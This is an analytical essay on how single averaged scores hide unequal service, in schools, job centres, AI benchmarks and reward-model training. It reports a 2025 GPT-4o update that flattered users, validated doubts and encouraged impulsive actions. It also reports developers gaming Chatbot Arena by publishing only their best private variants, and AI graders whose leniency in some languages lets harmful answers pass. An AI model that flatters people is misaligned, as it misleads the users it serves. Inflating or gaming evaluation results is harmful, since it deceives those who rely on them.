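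No Child Left Behind required each sufficiently large group of pupils in a school, as well as the school as a whole, to reach the state's target. These groups included the main ethnic groups, poor pupils, pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English. If any group missed the target, the whole school was counted as missing it.

The drawback is that small groups give unreliable results. Suppose a school has 150 pupils, each with a 65 percent chance of passing, and the target is a pass rate of 60 percent. Judged as a single group, the school will miss the target by bad luck about 9 percent of the time. Now divide the same pupils into five groups of 30. Each group has a 22 percent chance of falling short, and the chance that at least one does is

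1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.71

The school goes from very probably passing to very probably failing, with the same teaching and the same pupils. The groups overlap in practice, so the chance of failing rises less than this, but a school with a varied intake still has more ways to fail than one where almost everyone belongs to one group.

States dealt with this partly by ignoring groups below a minimum size. If the minimum is 30, a school with 29 pupils learning English faces no separate target for them. Another solution is to allow for chance. A margin of two standard errors would let a group of 30 pass with 13 successes, or 43 percent, but a school could then neglect that group badly before anyone noticed. Pooling several years of results makes the figures steadier but delays warnings.

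Group minimums also leave the pass mark in place, so teachers still have a reason to favour the borderline pupils in each group. JTPA had a looser rule, which covered only who got in. According to Barnow, a centre could earn a bonus only if at least 65 percent of its participants counted as hard to serve. Such a quota guarantees these clients places, but a centre can admit the most promising of them and then give them little help.

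### The Peterborough prison bond

None of these methods measures what would have happened without the service. The social impact bond launched in 2010 at Peterborough prison, in eastern England, tried to estimate this. Private investors put up about £5 million to help men leaving the prison after sentences of less than a year. The government would repay the investors only if these men were reconvicted less often than similar men released from other prisons. The comparison included every eligible man, whether or not he accepted help, so staff could not improve the result by working only with the most cooperative.

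The contract counted every reconviction in the year after release, not just whether a man was reconvicted. Under a yes-or-no measure, a man who reoffends in his first month already counts as a failure, so helping him for the other eleven can't improve the result. Under the count, reducing one man's reconvictions from six to four improves the result as much as preventing one reconviction for each of two other men. This gave staff a reason to work with the most persistent offenders, although a few of them can also swing the average.

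The first group of about 1,000 men had 8.4 percent fewer reconvictions than the comparison group, short of the 10 percent needed for an early payment. The reduction across the first two groups was 9 percent, above the overall threshold of 7.5 percent, and in 2017 the investors got their money back with a return of about 3 percent a year. By then, the government had ended the original arrangement before its planned third group because it was introducing supervision for all short-sentence prisoners, which would have left no similar group without support for comparison.

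A comparison group replaces guesswork about what would have happened anyway. A live comparison would probably have shown much sooner that the Work Programme's forecast for new claimants of Employment and Support Allowance was wrong. But matching relies on records, and the men at Peterborough may have differed from the comparison group in ways that the records did not show.

Subtracting the results that clients would have had anyway does less to stop neglect, because with a fixed caseload it does not change which client is worth an hour of a worker's time. At Peterborough, the protection against neglect came mainly from counting every man and every reconviction. The comparison mainly kept the government from paying for results that would have happened anyway.

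### Minimum service, weaker rewards and human judgement

A ministry can require a certain amount of help for everyone instead of altering the score, which removes part of the agent's discretion. In the earlier example, an hour of help cost a contractor £30 and raised a type B client's chance of work by 2 percentage points. Ten guaranteed hours would cost £300 and raise that chance by 20 points, which works out at £1,500 for each extra job. This is also the lowest fee at which the contractor would have chosen to help type B clients.

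A minimum number of hours reaches clients whom the ministry cannot identify in advance as hard to help. But it leaves caseworkers less free to spend time where it does the most good, and some clients will get ten hours they did not need. The larger risk is that the contractor provides the hours but little help, because officials can check that an appointment took place much more easily than whether it was useful.

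Weakening the incentive makes the agent care less about its score. With a smaller award, the job centre in the earlier example might have kept serving type B. Koning and Heinrich note that distortions have led some governments to withdraw performance-based incentives.

Weakening the reward also reduces any extra effort it was producing, and the Dutch contracts and the Welsh league tables both suggest that this effort can be worth having. A weaker reward suits an agency like the one in Corpus Christi, where caseworkers already wanted to help the neediest, but it will do little for the clients of a contractor that helps people only when doing so is profitable.

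The principal can replace all or part of the single number with the professional judgement of someone who looks at the work. An inspector can read a file and see that a man with a bad back had twelve phone calls and no medical advice, which a placement rate would not show. Inspection is somewhat slower and more expensive, and it makes agencies much harder to compare. The principal also has to trust inspectors not to favour agencies they like.

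Inspectors will probably be better at spotting neglect than at judging impact. Swiss caseworkers, who met their clients in person, chose services for them no better than chance, and an inspector reading the file afterwards has less information. It is much easier to tell whether a client got any help at all. A ministry with separate results for each group could use them to choose which files inspectors read, starting at the centres where the long-term unemployed are doing unusually badly.

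## AI developers judged by one evaluation score

A ministry can usually split its placement rate by group because it holds a record for each client, but a company choosing an AI model may have only the model's average score on a benchmark that someone else designed. The developer is the agent, and the principal is whoever acts on the score. That may be a business customer, a member of the public, or the developer's own managers deciding whether to release the model.

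Critics of single evaluation scores claim that an average hides unequal service, and that developers cause unequal service by pursuing the average. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, a model may perform poorly for speakers of a rare dialect because little text exists to train it on, and it might have performed just as poorly if nobody had published a score. Most of the research addresses only the first claim.

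### A higher average with worse service

Suppose 1,000 people each send a model one request. Nine hundred write in the standard form of their language and 100 write in a dialect. The developer can make only one improvement before the next release and must choose between model A and model B. The invented figures are the share of requests each model completes.

| Users | Current model | Model A | Model B |
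|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 900 writing the standard form | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| 100 writing the dialect | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| All 1,000 | 76% | 78% | 79.6% |

A buyer who sees only the average in the bottom row will choose B. This is a bad mistake if the buyer's customers mostly write in the dialect, because A completes 50% more of their requests than B does.

The average can also cause the unequal treatment, because a developer whose sales depend on the bottom row will build B, and the dialect users will get no improvement. Whether that is a distortion depends on what the principal wants, as it did for the job centre with a fixed caseload. B completes 36 more requests than the current model and A completes only 20 more, so a principal who counts every request equally would also want B.

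B has the higher average only if dialect users make up less than a sixth of the people tested. If the benchmark contains no dialect, A will appear no better than the current model.

### Differences between tasks

Models with nearly equal averages often have different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pooled the questions from 54 benchmarks, labelled them by subject and skill, and tested 15 models on a selection of them. Among pairs of models with similar overall scores in English, the median gap in those scores was 1.24 percentage points, but the same pairs typically differed by nearly 5 points within a subject such as science or culture. In nearly 30 percent of all pairs, the model that scored higher on science questions scored lower on questions about art and sport.

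The best-known ranking of AI models comes from Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site rates each model by roughly its share of wins, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Every vote counts equally, whatever the request was about.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 of these votes, covering 53 models, from April to July 2025. About 30 percent of the requests concerned programming. They sorted the requests into 53 categories and compared the ranking of models in each category with the overall ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of Anthropic's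 eight Claude models reached the overall top 20, but three of them were in the top five for data processing. A company that chose a model for that work from the overall top 20 would have missed all three.

A principal could ask for a warning when an average is a poor summary. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony for this purpose, and calculated it for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families. They first group a benchmark's questions into clusters on which the model behaves similarly. Each cluster then gets a weight

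pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

where wᵢ is the cluster's share of the questions, aᵢ is the model's accuracy on it, μ is the overall accuracy and b sets how quickly the weight falls as a cluster's accuracy moves away from the average. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, they calculate

Harmony = −(1/log k) × sum of pᵢ log pᵢ

for k clusters. Harmony is 1 if all the clusters have equal weight, and close to 0 if one cluster has nearly all of it.

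If the two groups of users in the example are treated as clusters, model B would have a Harmony of about 0.17. But a model that completed the same share of requests for both groups would score only about 0.47, because one group is nine times the size of the other. A low Harmony can therefore mean that a model's results are uneven, that one cluster makes up too much of the benchmark, or both.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also removed near-duplicate questions to make the benchmarks more balanced. Average accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but it changed substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, often by more than chance would explain. Some of this difference may arise because the procedure removed more questions from benchmarks with low Harmony. Because the clusters are groups of questions, we cannot tell from this study whether any group of people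 gets worse service.

### Differences between people

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) studied the 115 Chatbot Arena users in an early public dataset who had voted at least 25 times. It ranked the models separately for each person and compared each personal ranking with the ranking for everyone. The average correlation was 0.43 using the Elo rating method and only 0.04 using Bradley-Terry, another standard method. Taken at face value, the second figure means that the public ranking is almost no help in predicting which models a typical user will prefer.

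The researchers suggest that the second method is better at detecting personal taste. Noise is at least as likely an explanation. The dataset covered 20 models, so 25 votes would give each model an average of two or three contests, and a model that happened to win its only contest could end up near the top of that person's ranking. Personal rankings would then differ from the public one even if everyone had the same taste. Splitting each person's votes in half and checking whether the two halves agreed would help separate taste from chance. The study does support the weaker conclusion that users may differ widely, since even the 0.43 is compatible with large differences, but it does not establish how large they are.

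Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers could check whether people had completed a task. τ-Bench is a benchmark for AI customer-service assistants. Its retail tasks include changing an order and returning goods, and a second AI model normally plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) replaced that model with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person attempted four of 18 tasks with an assistant running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. An attempt succeeded if the shop's database ended up in the correct state and the assistant had given all the necessary information.

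In the United States, the researchers recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with about 40 people in most age groups. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---:|---:|
| 18 to 34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35 to 54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
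| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The overall American figure of 45.2 percent hides an 11-point gap between the two dialect groups, and a gap of nearly 19 points among the oldest users. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest group included only 22 African American Vernacular speakers, so the 19-point figure is imprecise. The two groups also differed in race, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance.

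The usual test could not have revealed any of this, because it has only one kind of customer. Seshadri and colleagues chose the 18 tasks so that the assistant's success rates with the simulated customer were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, which made the average 50 percent. Speakers of Standard American English had almost exactly that average, but speakers of African American Vernacular English were about 11 points below it. The close match for the first group was partly luck, because people did better than the simulation on the hardest tasks and worse on some moderately difficult ones, and these errors offset each other in the average. Across the six levels of difficulty, the simulation missed the real success rate by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

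Newer models may have a smaller gap. The study is evidence that an average can hide unequal service, but it does not explain how the gap arose, so it does not show that trying to raise an average caused it.

### Graders that favour some languages

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. If the grader is more lenient in some languages, even a separate score for each language can hide poor service.

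Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight automated graders the same requests and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by up to about half a point between languages. Hindi and Hebrew were among the highest, and Italian, French and Spanish among the lowest. In general, the less text a language had on the web, the more generous the scores were. Models tend to perform worse in languages with less web text, so the pattern in the scores is the opposite of what users would experience.

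The standard check on a grader tests whether it gives the better of two answers a higher score, and these graders often passed more than 90 percent of the time. The check cannot detect a bonus for a particular language, because both answers are in the same language and the bonus raises both scores without changing their order. The bonus matters when a developer applies one pass mark to every language. The share of answers that passed then differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One grader passed 23 percent of safety-related answers in English and 67 percent in Ukrainian, although the content was the same. Zhou and colleagues found smaller but still substantial gaps, of 14 to 33 points, with two more advanced graders.

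A developer could therefore publish its results by language in good faith and report that its model served Hindi speakers well, when part of the score came from the grader's leniency. If the same grader also screens out harmful answers, more of those answers will reach people who use the languages it grades leniently.

### Choosing which result to publish

Chatbot Arena is also the best-documented case of developers pursuing a single score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million contests between 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some large developers tested many private versions of a model on the site and made only the best one public. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

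Choosing the best of many tests inflates a score. If a developer submitted 27 identical models, their scores would still differ by chance, and the highest would average about two standard errors above the true value. The error shrinks if the site keeps collecting votes on the chosen model.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that a developer would gain only about 11 rating points by testing 50 versions and collecting 3,000 votes, and that even this gain would disappear with fresh votes. LMArena also says that its policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and that helping developers find their best model is useful. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, because several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it. LMArena nevertheless agreed to mark some scores as provisional until a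 model had collected another 2,000 votes after release.

The version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked on LMArena's leaderboard differed from the one Meta released. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." A policy that LMArena (2025) published that September limits the leaderboard to generally available models.

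These practices mislead buyers, but they do not require a developer to neglect any user. Publishing the best of 27 scores does not itself make the service worse for anyone. It resembles what JTPA's job-training centres did when they closed a trainee's file on the day that made their results look best. The harm to users would come from the time and money spent managing the score.

Training a model on Arena data is closer to the second claim, because it directs the developer's effort towards the kind of people who vote there. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they raised the Arena share of a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

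LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI grader, so the gain does not show what would happen on the live site. That is a fair objection to using the figure to estimate leaderboard gains. A more basic gap in the evidence is that a better result on Arena requests may simply benefit the people who make them. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing." To show neglect, a researcher would have to find other users whose service got worse, or who missed an improvement they would otherwise have had. The large share of programming requests suggests where to look but does not establish that anyone lost out.

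### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's managers faced a conflict between average results and individual judgement when they released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

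Before the release, managers had evidence that the model generally did well on automated tests and that users seemed to like it in an A/B test. The A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one, using averages of measures such as thumbs-up ratings and patterns of use. Some staff who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

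The managers had to decide whether a few people's subjective doubts were reason enough to hold back an update with good figures. They released it, and OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call."

This is the clearest case here of a developer acting on averages despite a warning, but it is less clear that the averages led it to neglect a particular group. Friendlier answers may have made most users slightly happier while harming those who were angry or distressed, which would fit the problem of averaging over different clients. Or the answers may have been worse for almost everybody, even though people liked them. In that case the fault lay in measuring whether users were pleased instead of whether they were better off, and separate figures for each group would not have revealed it. OpenAI did not publish results by type of user, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

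OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, leans towards the first explanation, saying that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference." But OpenAI's later promises fit either explanation. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and stop a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence came from human judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also suspected that a new training signal based on users' ratings had contributed to the sycophancy.

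### Whether developers have reason to neglect some users

The argument about job centres holds only if the agent can predict who will be hard to serve, has discretion over whom to help and cares about the reward. AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

AI developers rarely need to identify individual users who get worse answers. They only need to know that users of a certain language or dialect tend to get them, and anyone can find that out by testing. It is harder to establish whether developers do test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded 186 reports that developers published with their models. A report got 0 if it did not mention differences in performance between groups, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret. Cohere averaged 2.0, Google 1.33, OpenAI 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67.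 These grades measure only what the companies published, and a developer may know more than it reports.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Others cited a lack of staff and reliable methods. This suggests that some developers may not know which users their models serve badly, because they have no strong reason to find out, and so can neglect a group without deciding to.

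A surgeon can refuse a patient, but a developer usually releases the same model to everyone. Its discretion lies in choosing which languages to collect text in, which mistakes to fix and whom to recruit as testers. Many improvements help all users, much as a reorganised maths lesson in Texas seems to have helped pupils far from the pass mark. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably may do so in every dialect. This makes complete neglect less likely than in the Work Programme, where an hour spent on one client could not be spent on another. But shared improvements do not meet needs that only one group has, such as training text in its own language.

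If a model handles a language with 100,000 speakers badly, the developer has to pay for data and testers to improve it, and can spread that cost over only a small number of customers. The work does not raise the model's score on a benchmark that omits the language. However, those speakers can refuse to buy the product, a choice unlike that of a man referred to the Work Programme, who risked his benefits if he refused to take part. Revenue is also a kind of average, weighted by what each person spends, so it gives a developer a reason to serve a wealthy minority that a benchmark omits, but much less reason to serve a poor one.

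Using many benchmarks should weaken the incentive to pursue any one of them, because their contents differ. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that humanities and social science made up about a quarter of the questions in Chatbot Arena and more than half of those in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. A developer that improved only on the subjects most common in Chatbot Arena would probably do less well on MMLU. But adding benchmarks doesn't help a group that all of them leave out.

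Large buyers can also run their own tests. A shop that tried the GPT-4o assistant on its customers would learn more than it could from a public ranking, and a developer that wanted the shop's business would have to care about those customers. But the shop would probably summarise its trial in one success rate. In a trial like that of Seshadri and colleagues, that rate would be 45 percent, and the shop would not see that older speakers of African American Vernacular English completed only a third of their tasks.

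### The case for one score

A buyer comparing 50 models across 50 categories faces 2,500 scores. Most people will not read them, and a developer can advertise whichever category it leads. A single score, fixed in advance, makes this selective advertising harder. It also lets people follow progress over time. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* criticizes averages but accepts that they remain vital for tracking progress.

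An average misleads a buyer only when models have different strengths, because a model that is better for every group will also have the higher average. In 51 of the 53 Chatbot Arena categories that Jung and colleagues examined, the correlation with the overall ranking was at least 0.76, so the overall ranking is a reasonable first guide for many kinds of work. It is a much weaker guide to how well a model will serve different groups of people doing the same work, because the site's public categories describe requests, not the people who make them.

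### Separate results and weights chosen by the user

*Disaggregated evaluation* means reporting results separately for each group of users or type of task. In the example at the start of this section, a report with all three rows would show that B leaves results for dialect users unchanged. This addresses the first claim directly, but it addresses the second only if somebody acts on the figures, because a developer whose sales of B don't fall after it publishes the table still has no reason to build A.

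Reporting scores by group also requires someone to choose the groups. Researchers found the gap between American dialects because they thought to look for it and recruited people who spoke them. Developers seldom know a user's dialect or education, and collecting this information intrudes on privacy. Results for small groups are also noisy, as they are for small groups of pupils.

A cheaper method is to have an AI model imitate each group. In a small study, *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) had one model rephrase questions as Black and white men and women might ask them, then tested another model on the rephrased questions. Accuracy ranged from 60 percent for the imitated Black women to 75 percent for the imitated Black men. Such a test may detect a model's sensitivity to wording, but the wording may reflect the first model's stereotypes more than how people in those groups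 speak.

Instead of publishing every result and leaving buyers to study them, a leaderboard can let each buyer choose how much each group or task should count:

buyer's score = sum of (weight × result)

If half of a company's customers write in the dialect, the company can weight the two rows of the earlier table equally. Model A then scores 70 percent and model B 62 percent, which reverses their order. The company still gets a single score for each model, and a developer that wants its business has a reason to build A.

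Jung and colleagues built a tool for the Chatbot Arena data that lets users pick categories of request, set their weights, read examples and watch the ranking of models change. A team making a tutoring app for teenagers could exclude programming and give more weight to history and science. The researchers tried the tool with ten practitioners in 45-minute sessions. This was enough to learn how people might use it, but not whether it led them to choose better models.

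Changing the weights cannot correct mistaken votes. When one answer to a mathematical question was right and the other wrong, Arena users chose the right one only 74 percent of the time. The tool also weights kinds of request, so a company can emphasise customer service but not customers who speak a particular dialect. A buyer who chooses the weights can also set a group's weight to zero. A company that earns little from its dialect-speaking customers may do this, and the developer will then have as little reason to serve them as it had under the public average.

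## AI models trained on one averaged reward

During training, the developer is the principal and the model is the agent. Whether the model neglects some users depends partly on how training uses the averaged reward.

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe the usual procedure for tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems. The model writes several answers to each request in a batch, and each answer earns a reward, often 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. After each batch, the procedure adjusts the model's settings, aiming for the highest possible value of

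mean, over all requests, of the model's average reward on each request

Each request pushes the settings in the direction that would raise its own reward, and the procedure averages the pushes. If 90 percent of requests come from one group of users and 10 percent from another,

overall push = 0.9 × (large group's average push) + 0.1 × (small group's average push)

The small group also benefits when both pushes point the same way, as they might for a change that helps the model follow instructions. If they point in opposite directions, the model moves in the large group's direction unless the small group's push is more than nine times as strong.

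### A style that most users like

Suppose a chatty style is worth 1 point of reward to 90 percent of users and costs the other 10 percent 5 points each.

| Style the model uses | Reward for the 90% | Reward for the 10% | Mean reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatty for everyone | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| Chatty only for those who like it | +1 | 0 | +0.9 |

If the model has to use one style for everyone, training on the mean favours the chatty one, because the average gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points. A rule that protects the worst-served group rejects that style. The mean does reflect how much the small group loses, and training on it would also reject the chatty style if each user in that group lost more than 9 points, or if the group made up more than a sixth of all users.

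The mean is highest in the bottom row, where each group gets the style it prefers. If requests contain clues about who wrote them, training on the mean pushes the model towards that result. A job centre, by contrast, could neglect harder clients only because it could recognise them. If the reward is accurate, averaging harms the small group here only when the model cannot tell the groups apart or has seen too few of the small group's requests to learn what they want.

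### One reward learned from people who disagree

No program can reliably check whether a reply is tactful. Developers therefore often show people two answers and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, called a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. The scores are fitted so that

chance of preferring answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

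In the style example, 90 percent of raters would choose the chatty answer. The scores that fit these choices put the chatty style ahead by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2 points. The gap would still be 2.2 if each person in the small group lost 50 points instead of 5, although the true mean would then be −4.1, because the raters said which answer they preferred but not by how much.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. If data is unlimited and every pair of answers is compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

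Under this rule, the largest group's first choice can lose. Suppose 60 percent of raters like a long answer best, then a medium one, then a short one. The other 40 percent like the medium answer best, then the short one, then the long one. Sixty percent of raters prefer the long answer to each alternative. For the medium answer, the figure is 40 percent against the long one and 100 percent against the short one, which averages to 70 percent. The medium answer wins, even though most raters prefer the long one.

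A model trained on one averaged reward can fail a minority of users even when they have a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on customer feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which saves most users a little time but may keep some poorer students from learning how they could afford college.

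Ranking answers by their true average benefit would have kept the information about grants, because it helps poorer students so much. The information was left out because the comparisons did not record the size of that benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average benefit in some cases, such as when raters differ only by random noise that affects every answer in the same way.

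### How many raters a minority needs

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a single reward model predicts the choices of two groups with different preferences. They varied the ratio of the groups in the training data. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted which answer a member of each group would prefer.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
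|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once the minority fell to a third of the raters, the reward model was no more accurate for them than guessing, which would be right half the time. Most of the loss of accuracy came from being outnumbered at all, and a further fall to one rater in eleven added less. An average over raters would have hidden the problem, because accuracy weighted by group size is about 69 percent in both the top and bottom rows.

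Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward for each group and then training the model to maximise

the smallest, over all groups, of the group's mean reward

The method sorts raters into groups without anyone having to label them. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats the last two steps. In the tests, it had sorted every rater correctly after four rounds.

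When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the minority preferred the answers of a chatbot trained on a single reward to those of the original chatbot about 45 percent of the time. With the new method, the figure was between 56 and 60 percent for each of three pairs of groups, and the majority did no worse. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results, the final test used only 50 requests, and real people may not fall into two distinct groups.

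Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, without sorting people. A wide range is a sign of disagreement. They tested the model on a mix of comparisons, some made under an instruction to prefer helpful answers and others under an instruction to prefer harmless ones. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Judging each answer by the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13 percent, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68 to 66 percent. Because the disagreement was between two instructions, the test does not show how well the method would protect a minority of users.

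Research on training models to reflect disagreement has grown, but much of it does not examine particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found that only 29 stated both what the model should do about disagreement and which measured population it should reflect. Some of these works tested whether a model could present the range of views people hold, but none did so for a particular country or subgroup. The review did not cover the whole field.

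Wu and Bodhwani also give an example of why the choice of population matters. In two groups of equal size, 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps these figures is badly wrong about both groups but still matches the overall result of 50 percent exactly.

### Training for the worst-served group

A developer that knows which group each training example comes from can protect the worst-served group directly. Researchers usually write the method in terms of *loss*, a measure of error that training tries to reduce. Ordinary training minimises

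sum over groups of (group's share of examples × group's average loss)

Worst-group training minimises

the largest of the groups' average losses

The procedure gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, so their examples count for more.

The best-known study, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), credits the basic approach to two earlier papers. It tested the approach on models that classify photographs and sentences. In one task, the model had to tell water birds from land birds, but most of the water birds appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a water bird on land. A model could score well by looking at the background, but it would then misclassify these birds. The other tasks had similar misleading patterns. Most of the blond people in a set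 of celebrity photographs were women, and sentences containing words such as "never" usually contradicted the sentence they were paired with.

| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, worst-group training | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, worst-group training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Water birds and land birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Blond and dark hair | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
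| Whether sentences agree | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The method raised results for the worst group by 11 to 41 points and lowered the average by 1 to 4 points. This is better evidence about cause than most studies of job centres or schools provide, because the researchers trained the same kind of model on the same data and changed how it was trained. Training for the average left the worst group with poorer results than it could have had. But the groups were types of photographs and sentences, and the models were much simpler than a chatbot.

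Worst-group training has drawbacks besides the lower average. As with reporting scores by group, somebody has to choose the groups, and every training example also needs a group label. Rare groups have few examples to learn from. With ordinary settings, both average and worst-group training classified hair correctly in almost every training photograph, so worst-group training had almost no errors left to correct. On new photographs, both were right only 41 percent of the time for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues got the large gains in the table only after limiting how closely the models could fit their training examples.

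Simply giving rare groups more weight is less dependable. It worked nearly as well on the photographs, but on the sentences the worst group's accuracy was 64.8 percent, slightly below ordinary training, because the model had focused on a rare group at the expense of others. A principal that sets a higher fee for hard clients risks a similar mistake if it has to guess the right fee.

### Why very hard tasks teach little

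A school judged by its pass rate gains most from tutoring pupils near the pass mark. Rewards of 1 or 0 have a similar effect on a model, though nobody decides whom to tutor. If the model solves a task with probability p, the variance of its reward is

p(1 − p)

If a model earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Variance matters because training often works by comparing good and bad attempts at the same task. If the model makes 16 attempts at a task with p = 0.01, there is an 85 percent chance that they all fail, which leaves no successful attempt to compare with the failures.

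GRPO, a popular training method, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task, then divides the difference by the standard deviation to strengthen the signal from tasks where rewards vary little. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), which is about choosing tasks of suitable difficulty, also derives how GRPO's signal depends on p(1 − p). The next table uses Heckel and colleagues' formulas to show how much weight three methods give a task. They designed the third method to favour hard tasks.

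| Chance of solving the task | Plain mean: p(1 − p) | GRPO: √(p(1 − p)) | Favouring hard tasks: 1 − p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Some researchers complain that GRPO gives very hard and very easy tasks too much weight, which seems to contradict the table. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) helps explain the discrepancy. GRPO weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about five times as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5. But the signal that could produce the improvement is about 25 times weaker at p = 0.01, so the hard task has about a fifth as much influence as the task at p = 0.5.

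GRPO can also give too little credit for a rare success, a bias that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a task and succeeds once in 16 attempts. GRPO uses the observed success rate of about 6 percent, so it gives the successful attempt a credit of 3.9 instead of the 9.9 that the true rate would give.

Heckel and colleagues tested whether favouring hard tasks helps. They trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles, which it initially solved about 2 percent of the time. Its success rate levelled off at about 74 percent with GRPO and the plain mean, but reached about 80 percent with methods that favoured hard tasks. The methods performed about equally well until the success rate reached the mid-seventies, when many of the remaining failures were on hard puzzles. Favouring hard tasks also helped on school maths problems,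 but made no noticeable difference for models that had already learned to reason and began at 30 or 40 percent.

In the puzzle test, giving more weight to hard tasks raised the average, whereas worst-group training lowered it slightly. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) suggests this may be because treating all questions alike wastes computing on ones the model has already mastered, while progress on hard ones has to wait for a rare correct answer.

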